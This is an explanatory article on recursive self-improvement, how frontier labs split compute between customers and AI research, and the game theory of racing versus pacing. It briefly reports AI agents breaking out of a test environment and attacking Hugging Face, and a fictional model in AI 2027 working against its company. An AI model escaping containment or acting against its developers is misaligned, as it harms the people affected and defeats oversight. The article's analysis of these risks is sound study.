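# Recursive self-improvement and the race to devote compute to AI research

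## Recursive self-improvement and the uses of a lab's computing power

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. In the extreme case, AI does all of the research. The process requires compute, meaning chips and the time they spend running. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, also need compute to serve paying customers. A lab that expects its models to speed up its research therefore has reason to move chips from serving customers to research, and to worry about rivals who do so sooner.

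### From Good's machine to current usage

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord spells out an unstated step in this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The process has to repeat, so the second machine must be able to build a third, and the third a fourth, each better at designing machines than the last.

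Good had been making versions of the argument for years. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) describes a machine "put to work designing an even better machine". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) is more guarded than the famous version. In it, Good defined "explosive" only as far faster than ever before in any science, and allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it. He also guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978.

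The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase, and perhaps with coining it. Yudkowsky used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) to define a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve itself. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, and advised designers to plan for one that took weeks or hours.

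Good was certain that there would be an intelligence explosion, but in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) Yudkowsky treated this as an open question whose answer depends on a number. He illustrated it with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. In such a pile each neutron leads, on average, to *k* new ones. As the team drew out a control rod in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time, until *k* passed 1 and the count kept climbing. At a *k* of 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. The corresponding number for AI would be the return on using intelligence to get more intelligence. If that return is too low, the process dies out, however clever the first machine is. Yudkowsky added that nobody understood minds as well as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody could calculate the threshold in advance.

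Discussion of recursive self-improvement has moved from a lone program that edits itself to a company in which staff and AI agents (programs, built on AI models, that carry out long tasks on their own) together train the next model. Definitions vary a lot. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve the term for an AI that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and add that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. Ord uses it for the whole range, from research that people still do almost entirely themselves to research that involves no people, and includes gains that soon stop. A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean only that programmers have good tools.

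### Four things that share the name

Much of the confusion goes away once four things have separate names:

- Help with research: models write code, run trials or suggest ideas, and people do the rest.
- Full automation: AI does all of the research, from choosing the question to judging the result.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.
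- Intelligence explosion: capability grows very rapidly because AI does AI research. Some formal models define it more strictly, as growth without limit in finite time.

AI's help with research can grow for years without turning into full automation. The usual reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. If people keep a fifth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only five times as fast. In a mild case of this, Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes another reason automation might remain incomplete. Each time AI takes over a task, researchers may find that further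 progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

Research taste, the judgement of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up, is the part of the work most often said to resist automation. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model of April 2026 proposed a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another model that could see how the session ended. On 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. That is a real advance on earlier models, but it looks more like a useful second opinion than a replacement for the researcher. Favaro and Clark answer that most AI progress is incremental anyway (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it) and that taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. They may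 be right, but evidence of this kind won't settle the question soon. Toner and colleagues report that participants at the Georgetown workshop who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's observations.

Even if AI takes over all the research, progress may not keep accelerating, because two forces oppose each other. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Each gain in efficiency makes the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which speeds up the search for the next gain. But researchers find the easy ideas first, which slows the search down. Cunningham and colleagues express the balance as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If a one per cent rise in efficiency increases the pace of new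 improvements by more than one per cent, including all direct and indirect effects, growth accelerates by itself. If the pace rises by less, growth slows, even with no humans involved.

A made-up example shows how much turns on this. Let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. With an elasticity of 1.5, the next doubling takes a little over four months and the one after that takes three. With an elasticity of 0.5 the sequence runs six months, eight and a half, twelve. Both labs have automated everything; only one of them is accelerating. The reverse can happen too. The condition requires human labour to stay constant, and a constant staff is not an absent one, so a lab could in principle reach self-sustaining acceleration while people still did some of the work. (On a rough calibration, the authors think the feedback is still below the threshold, though strengthening.)

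The last gap, between self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion, depends on how explosion is defined. A few years of shortening doublings would probably meet Good's loose standard of 1962. The strict definition, which requires capability to become infinite within a finite time, is much harder to meet. An elasticity that stays at 1.5 would meet it, because infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Ord shows that acceleration can also continue for ever without meeting it. If *A* is capability and improvements arrive at a rate of *A* × log *A*, the growth rate is log *A*, which keeps rising, but capability is finite at every date. The elasticity in that case is always above one but falls towards it.

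The vertical curve also faces a physical obstacle. Ord calls the time an AI system takes to build its successor the generation time. Unless it shrinks towards zero, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each successor improves on the last. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, the eleventh doubling would have to take less than six days. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. The practical question is how far fast growth would go before something stopped it, and for a lab, chips are among the most likely limits.

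### What a lab does with its chips

A frontier lab uses compute in four main ways. It runs trained models for customers, which brings in revenue. It carries out final training runs, which produce models for release or for the lab's own use. It runs experiments whose results guide later models. And it runs research agents, which are copies of its own models that write code, plan experiments and read the results.

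All of this except the compute used to serve customers is research compute, and the research share is the fraction of a lab's total compute that goes to it. Experimental compute is the part of research compute used for trial runs. Inference compute is the compute used to run a model that has finished training, whether a customer or one of the lab's own agents is using it.

Testing a research idea uses a lab's compute at several stages. For example, a researcher suspects that presenting the training data in a different order would let a model reach the same capability with a tenth less compute. An AI agent uses inference compute to look through earlier results, write the code and propose a set of trials. The lab then uses experimental compute to train a batch of small models, some with the new ordering and some without, while agents watch for crashes, fix bugs and analyse the results. Many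 ideas fail at this stage. Those that succeed need larger trials, because results from small models may not hold for larger ones. If the idea passes those too, the lab includes it in the next final training run along with many other changes. Customers and researchers then use the finished model, often researchers first, since labs commonly use new models internally before releasing them to the public, according to Toner and colleagues. If the new model is better at research than the old one, the lab can take the next idea through these stages faster.

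Anthropic tested part of this path by giving a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 per agent-hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Within those limits, the agents did research that people would otherwise have done, with money spent on compute instead of salaries.

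Because of that substitution, the four uses compete more for chips as AI improves. Much the same chips can do all four jobs, and a lab cannot quickly get more of them. When people wrote all the code, a shortage of researchers limited how many trials a lab wanted to run. Agents remove that limit by producing more ideas worth testing, but the tests and the agents both need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if capable agents and experimental compute are strong complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other, a lab with too few chips for trials would gain little from having brilliant agents.

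Labs would find it hard to drop their customers, whose payments help finance next year's chips, both directly and by impressing investors. A lab that deprives its products of computing power to speed up research may have a better model in six months but fewer chips to train the next one. Efficiency gains ease the conflict somewhat, because a model that needs less computing power to run frees chips for other uses. Outsiders mostly have to estimate how labs divide their computing power, because labs publish little about it.

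### When competition becomes an arms race

In an arms race, unlike much ordinary competition between companies, each side's effort raises the effort that the other side thinks it needs. Germany's naval building before 1914 alarmed Britain, Britain built more battleships in reply, and this gave German planners a reason to build more. An arms race has no natural end, because each side is trying to stay ahead of the other. Beliefs are enough to keep it going, even when they are wrong. During the Cold War, American fears of a "missile gap" helped drive spending on missiles, although the Soviet lead was imaginary.

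For AI labs, this effort is research compute. If one lab raises the share of its compute that goes to research, and its rivals expect only a slightly better product to result, they can respond with lower prices or better service, as firms usually do. Recursive self-improvement changes the calculation because the better model is also a better researcher, which helps build the next model. Ord notes that this would widen the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If capability (on some suitable scale) doubles every six months, a lab three months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, that lab has only an eighth.

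Secrecy makes it harder for labs to judge their rivals, because a lab may use its best model internally for some time before outsiders learn what it can do. Rivals therefore have to respond to what they fear it can do. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Good was more optimistic about rivalry. In 1962, he wrote that if the first two machines appeared in America and Russia, they would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one.

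In late 2026 the leading competitors are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, are also competing. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Axios reported that in May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the odds at more than 60% that some model will have trained its own successor from start to finish before 2029.

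People who study this pressure hold four main views. Some think no lab can safely hold back, because whoever moves compute into research first may gain a lead that nobody can later close. Others think the race leaves every lab worse off, since rivals match each other's moves and all end up with higher costs and greater dangers. Sceptics doubt that better AI speeds up AI research enough to drive such a race. Advocates of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping development, think labs and governments can relieve the pressure with shared limits, such as a cap on the share of compute devoted to AI research or a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

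## The case that no lab can afford to hold back

Someone can believe that the race in AI research is dangerous and still expect every lab to join it, even if no one is reckless. The argument starts with a single lab deciding how to use its chips. It then adds AI that improves AI, which makes research worth more, and competition from rivals, which means a lab stands to lose a lot if it comes second.

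### One lab and its chips

A lab with a fixed stock of chips should keep moving them from serving customers to research as long as the next chip would earn more in research, and stop when it would earn the same in either place. Beyond that point, the chips would earn more serving customers.

A formula with made-up numbers shows how the best research share changes when research becomes more valuable. Let *s* be the research share, and let

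value = 100(1 − *s*) + *R*√*s*

The first term is income from customers, which is 100 if they get every chip and falls by one for each percentage point of chips the lab diverts to research. The second term is the value of that research, scaled by *R*. The square root gives research diminishing returns, so four times the chips produce only twice the results.

Moving one more percentage point of compute into research always costs the lab 1 in lost sales and earns it about *R*/(200√*s*), which shrinks as *s* grows. The best share is where the two are equal, at *s* = (*R*/200)², or 25% when *R* is 100. At a share of 10%, the next point would earn about 1.6, so the lab should put more into research. At 50%, it would earn only 0.7, so the lab has already put in too much.

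If *R* rises from 100 to 150, the best share rises from 25% to about 56%, so a 50% increase in the value of research more than doubles the chips devoted to it. The size of the increase depends on how fast returns diminish. With a fourth root instead of a square root, the same rise in *R* would raise the best share from 25% to only about 43%.

Recursive self-improvement should raise *R*, because a research result then adds value to later research as well as to the product. Suppose a better model is worth 100 in sales and adds a third as much value through the next round of research, which passes on a third of its own gain, and so on. The total is 100 + 33 + 11 + …, or 150. If each round passed on half, *R* would be 200 and the best share would be 100%. No real lab could put all its compute into research for long, because customers help pay for the chips, which the formula leaves out.

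Nobody knows how much each round of improvement passes on to the next. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 newsletter essay, the policy writer Dean Ball starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a lab relying on human researchers gets about four times as much out of the same compute each year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, a lab with ten times as many, most of them AI agents, would get forty times as much. Ball thinks this is unlikely, because people may already have found most of the worthwhile gains, and he also considers eightfold and 4.8-fold gains. Even the lowest figure would raise *R* slightly, and more recent evidence points to a figure well above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which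 found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution.

So far, though, the lab has only a weak reason to hurry. With *R* at 150, a lab that moves to the best share gets a total value of about 156, while a lab that stays at 25% gets 150. A cautious board might willingly accept that 4% loss in exchange for a calmer pace. The presence of other labs makes the loss from holding back much larger.

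### Two labs

A lab that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors to the leader, and recursive self-improvement may widen the gap. The value of research to one lab therefore depends on how much research the others are doing.

Suppose a lab's chance of coming first equals its share of the total research done by it and its rival. With three units of research against the rival's one, it has a 75% chance, and a fourth unit would raise that to 80%. If the rival goes up to three units, the lab's chance falls to 50%, but a fourth unit now adds seven percentage points instead of five. The rival's extra research has made the lab's next unit more valuable, which is the same as raising *R*. But against a rival with 30 units, a fourth unit would add less than three points, and the lab might sensibly leave the race and sell something else. In this simple model, the pressure is greatest between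 labs that are nearly level.

A simple game between two labs shows the result of that pressure. Each lab can either restrain itself, keeping its research share where it would be without a rival, or race. In each cell, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

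If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, so Lab A has reason to race without predicting Lab B's choice or thinking badly of it. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both confessed. If the labs promised each other restraint, each would still do best by breaking the promise, unless something outside the game punished it.

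A lab has two motives to race. One is temptation, since it could get 4 instead of 3 by racing while its rival holds back. The other is fear, since it could get 1 instead of 2 by holding back while its rival races. Lab leaders mostly talk about fear. A lab moved only by fear would stop if it could be sure the others had stopped, but a lab moved by temptation would keep racing.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

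Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will gain a decisive military advantage over all others.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain what he means by a "decisive" advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the US-led coalition. But the coalition's weapons were some 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years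 in superintelligence might matter as much as that gap did. If AI research accelerates sharply, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

He argues that China could compete. By his estimate, its domestically made chips cost only two or three times as much for the same performance, and in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs' better algorithms might be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thinks the labs' security is so poor that China could steal the algorithms.

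Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty for reasons that fit the game closely. He compares an AI treaty with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A country that cheated by building more would have gained little, since the other side could still destroy it. A treaty that left both sides with none would be much more fragile, because the first to rebuild a few would have the other at its mercy. He thinks AI resembles the second case. Once both governments believe that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", each has too much to gain from a secret sprint. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

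Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to build a long lead and then use part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point or by giving a large fraction of compute to safety work. A two-year lead would leave time for this, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere, in exchange for agreeing to safety rules. He argues for going fast now so that the coalition can slow down later, and this argument fails if the lead never becomes long enough to allow it.

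### How AI 2027 divides the chips

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors described the same pressures in a month-by-month story. AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in "twin arms races" against its domestic competitors and against China's leading developer, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its models primarily to do AI research. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 it has a model that can triple the pace. OpenBrain says it is withholding this model from the public because it is dangerous, but it does so largely because it wants to use the model for research.

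The scenario includes an estimate of how OpenBrain divides its compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) started with the little public information about OpenAI and projected the shares forward. The last column assumes that the company is racing.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | April–June 2027 | October–December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
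| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 21% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Most of the growth is in experiments, whose share rises almost ninefold, while the share for agents stops at 6%. Dean reasons that once a lab has hundreds of thousands of capable AI researchers, any more would only wait for chips to test their ideas. In the story's June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% for their experiments. Algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would with people alone. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because half of normal progress comes from adding chips, and the supply of chips is not growing any faster.

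Customers lose most of their share of compute in the forecast, ending 2027 with 13%, but the company's total stock grows 60-fold, so they still get more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024. Dean also expects revenue to rise from about $4 billion to $140 billion over the same period. A lab growing that fast can greatly change how it divides its compute without shutting down existing work, so the change is easier than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes a fixed stock.

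The figures are a weak prediction, but they do show what people who take the race seriously expect a racing lab to do. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and its starting point may already have been wrong. The forecast puts customers at 30% of the compute in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research that year.

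The dilemma is sharpest in September 2027 of the story, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model is working against it and asks to shelve the model. But the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and "a unilateral pause in capabilities progress could hand the AI lead to China". The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither.

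Some of the scenario's politics have been reversed in reality. In it, the losing labs ask the government to slow the leader, and the leader's friends in the White House refuse. In September 2026, the leading labs made that request themselves.

### The argument in 2026

Anthropic made its version of this argument in June 2026. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that one lab could pause fairly easily on its own, but that doing so would mostly change who was in the lead. Anthropic warned that a pause might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. According to Quartz (2026), the company thought a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

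The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said no lab would slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios covered the problem under the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and worried that governments afraid of falling behind would accept catastrophic risks. Experts likewise told Fortune (2026) that labs wanted the government to step in because a company that slowed down by itself would lose ground to less careful rivals.

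By September the labs' leaders were making the argument themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had made its models safe and observable enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take only the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which sets a lab back much less than slowing down would. He thought the second step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, needed agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government help.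 The third, an understanding with authoritarian governments, had to be global.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had already added a related condition to its safety policy's promise to delay models that might cause a catastrophe. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios, the company now intends to hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead, applied to a company. When several labs are nearly level, such a promise may seldom bind any of them, because it applies only to a lab that is clearly ahead.

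Investors add to the pressure. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin agrees that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Martin also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their chief executives called for a slowdown. AI stocks fell that week. A lab that slows down may therefore find it harder to raise money for chips, even if no rival takes advantage.

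The American government accepted the argument about countries but drew the opposite conclusion. In June David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead by regulating too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A day after the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, noted that his comments put government support for a slowdown in doubt. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Congress was also too divided to act.

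Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that a company that really believed its technology was unsafe could just stop, and did not need anyone to force it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's. This broadly fits the White House's position, because if one American lab stops, others carry on and the country keeps its lead. The lab that stopped would be worse off, however. From its point of view, its rivals would build the same dangerous thing a little later, and it would have no say in how. Kratsios is right that a lab can stop, but the labs claim that stopping alone would achieve little and hurt them badly.

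In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which observers greeted as a leap forward. One lab evidently survived a short pause, so "no lab can afford to hold back" is not true in the most literal sense, though this case tells us little about a pause of six months.

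### Where the argument could fail

The payoffs in the game are assumptions, and different payoffs lead to different behaviour. The case against holding back depends mainly on four assumptions: that the prize is large, that a lead lasts, that rivals will not hold back in return, and that the winner survives.

Of the claimed benefits of winning the race, a decisive military advantage is the easiest to doubt. The Gulf War shows what an army can do with weapons that are decades ahead, already built, and in the hands of trained soldiers, but not that a country with a better AI model could design, manufacture and deploy such weapons before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner admits that practical obstacles could slow things down. His best reply is that some advantages, such as superhuman hacking, would need very little manufacturing. Kannegieter (2024) objected that *Situational Awareness* based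 its claim that AGI was imminent on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Two years later, the timing looks less far-fetched, but the decisive military advantage remains a conjecture.

A company stands to gain customers, investors and a better research tool, a prize that is less dramatic but easier to believe in. That prize is very large only if the research tool is very good. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that works on automating software engineering, argued in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that automated research would not drive enormous progress without more chips. If he is right, *R* rises only modestly, and a lab's loss from holding back is closer to the 4% in the earlier example than to the end of the lab.

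The payoff for racing alone depends on whether a lead lasts. Suppose rivals copy a leader's advances so quickly that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. If Lab B holds back, Lab A now does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. If Lab B races, Lab A should still race. Each lab's choice therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if a lab thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above two-thirds. Many of the lab leaders quoted above talk as if they were in this game rather than the original one. They ask for assurance that others will slow down, but in a true prisoner's dilemma a lab would race even if it had that assurance.

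Aschenbrenner expects a lead of months to be decisive, but he also expects China to steal American algorithms with ease. If theft is that easy, faster research in California also speeds up research in China, which is why he puts security ahead of almost everything else. The two ideas are compatible in AI 2027, a scenario in which Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, but the Chinese lab DeepCent still moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace because it has less compute.

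The assumption that rivals will not reciprocate matters only when the labs face the choice repeatedly, because in a single round racing is best whatever the other lab does. In one version of the repeated game, the labs choose every quarter, and each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races permanently. A lab that cheats gains one point in the first quarter (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every quarter after that (2 instead of 3). Cheating therefore does not benefit a lab that values next quarter at least half as much as this one. If the rival takes two quarters to notice, the cheater gains a point in each of them, and the threshold rises from 50% to about 71%.

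A lab has less reason to value future cooperation if it thinks the race may soon be over, so recursive self-improvement does strengthen the case for racing. If a few months of secret progress could decide the race, the threat of retaliation would be a weak deterrent, because a lab that stopped holding back would be too far ahead by the time its rivals responded. Secrecy makes this worse. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that labs might keep their best models private once those models were driving most of their research. Reciprocity is much more likely to work when progress is slower and easier to see. Letting outside evaluators into the labs, as Amodei proposes, would help rivals learn sooner that a lab had stopped holding back.

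People who say that rivals would refuse to reciprocate are more confident than the evidence warrants. Other lab leaders backed Amodei's call within a day, although they all endorsed a *coordinated* slowdown, which commits nobody to going first. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even Xi Jinping's stance with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Kratsios himself expected useful talks with Beijing about shared dangers. None of this proves that China would keep an agreement, but neither government has yet offered the other a limit on AI research to see how it would respond.

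In the game, a lab that races alone gets 4 however dangerous the system it builds. People who accept the rest of the argument often reject this number, because the winner may not survive. Aschenbrenner wrote that a country which barely stayed ahead in a close race would probably win a "pyrrhic victory", having come to the edge of destroying itself along with everyone else. He proposed building a lead of around two years. If Sacks's estimate from June 2026 is right, the United States has less than half of that.

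## The case that the race defeats everyone in it

A lab that races may lose control of what it builds, or a frightened rival may attack its data centres before it can finish. Some researchers think these dangers are large enough to make racing a mistake even for the likely winner. They argue that even a company or government that cared only about itself would do better if everyone held back.

### Trading safety for speed

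Much of the later work on this question builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and µ.
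- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ is the importance of skill. When µ is high, teams differ a lot in capability and cutting corners gains them little.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, where *c* is its capability and *s* is the share of possible precautions it takes. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is how much worse it is to lose to a working AI than to win with one. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes half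 of them and scores 0.4. The winning team's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ from the cut. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes those wins riskier, for a loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is above 1, they take every precaution. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

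With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and µ at 1, both teams cut safety to *s* = 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had taken every precaution, but the winner now has an even chance of causing a disaster. Each team's expected payoff therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

When µ is 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
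|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more bitterness predictably make the race more dangerous. Information has a less obvious effect. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the safety level the leader can keep depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* measures the bitterness between them. To deter the runner-up, the leader has to lower *s* to Δ/*e*, where the two payoffs are equal. Between the bitterest rivals (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.9 ahead can keep its safety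 at 0.9, but one who is only 0.1 ahead has to cut it to 0.1 and wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to give up safety for speed. Often the race isn't close, and giving up safety would only endanger a win the team would have had anyway. A team that knows where it stands can tell when the race is close enough for doing so to be worth the risk.

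There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Complete ignorance is always safest, but full information can be safer than partial information when µ and *e* are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% under full information and 78% under partial information.

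This doesn't necessarily count against letting outside evaluators into the labs, as Amodei proposes, because the model covers only information about capability. A lab that learns its rival is a month behind has a reason to cut corners, but learning that the rival is still holding back gives it a reason to hold back too. The model can't represent the second effect, because each team chooses once and none can decline to build. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

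### When the winner shares the risk

In the two-lab game, danger can reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, just as fast copying can. If a lab that races alone gets 4 when it keeps control of its system and 0 when it doesn't, a 37.5% chance of losing control brings the average down to 2.5. The rest of the game stays the same:

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
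| **Lab A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

As with fast copying, each lab now does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Any chance above 25% of losing control would have produced the same result. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each lab will hold back only if it is confident that the other will.

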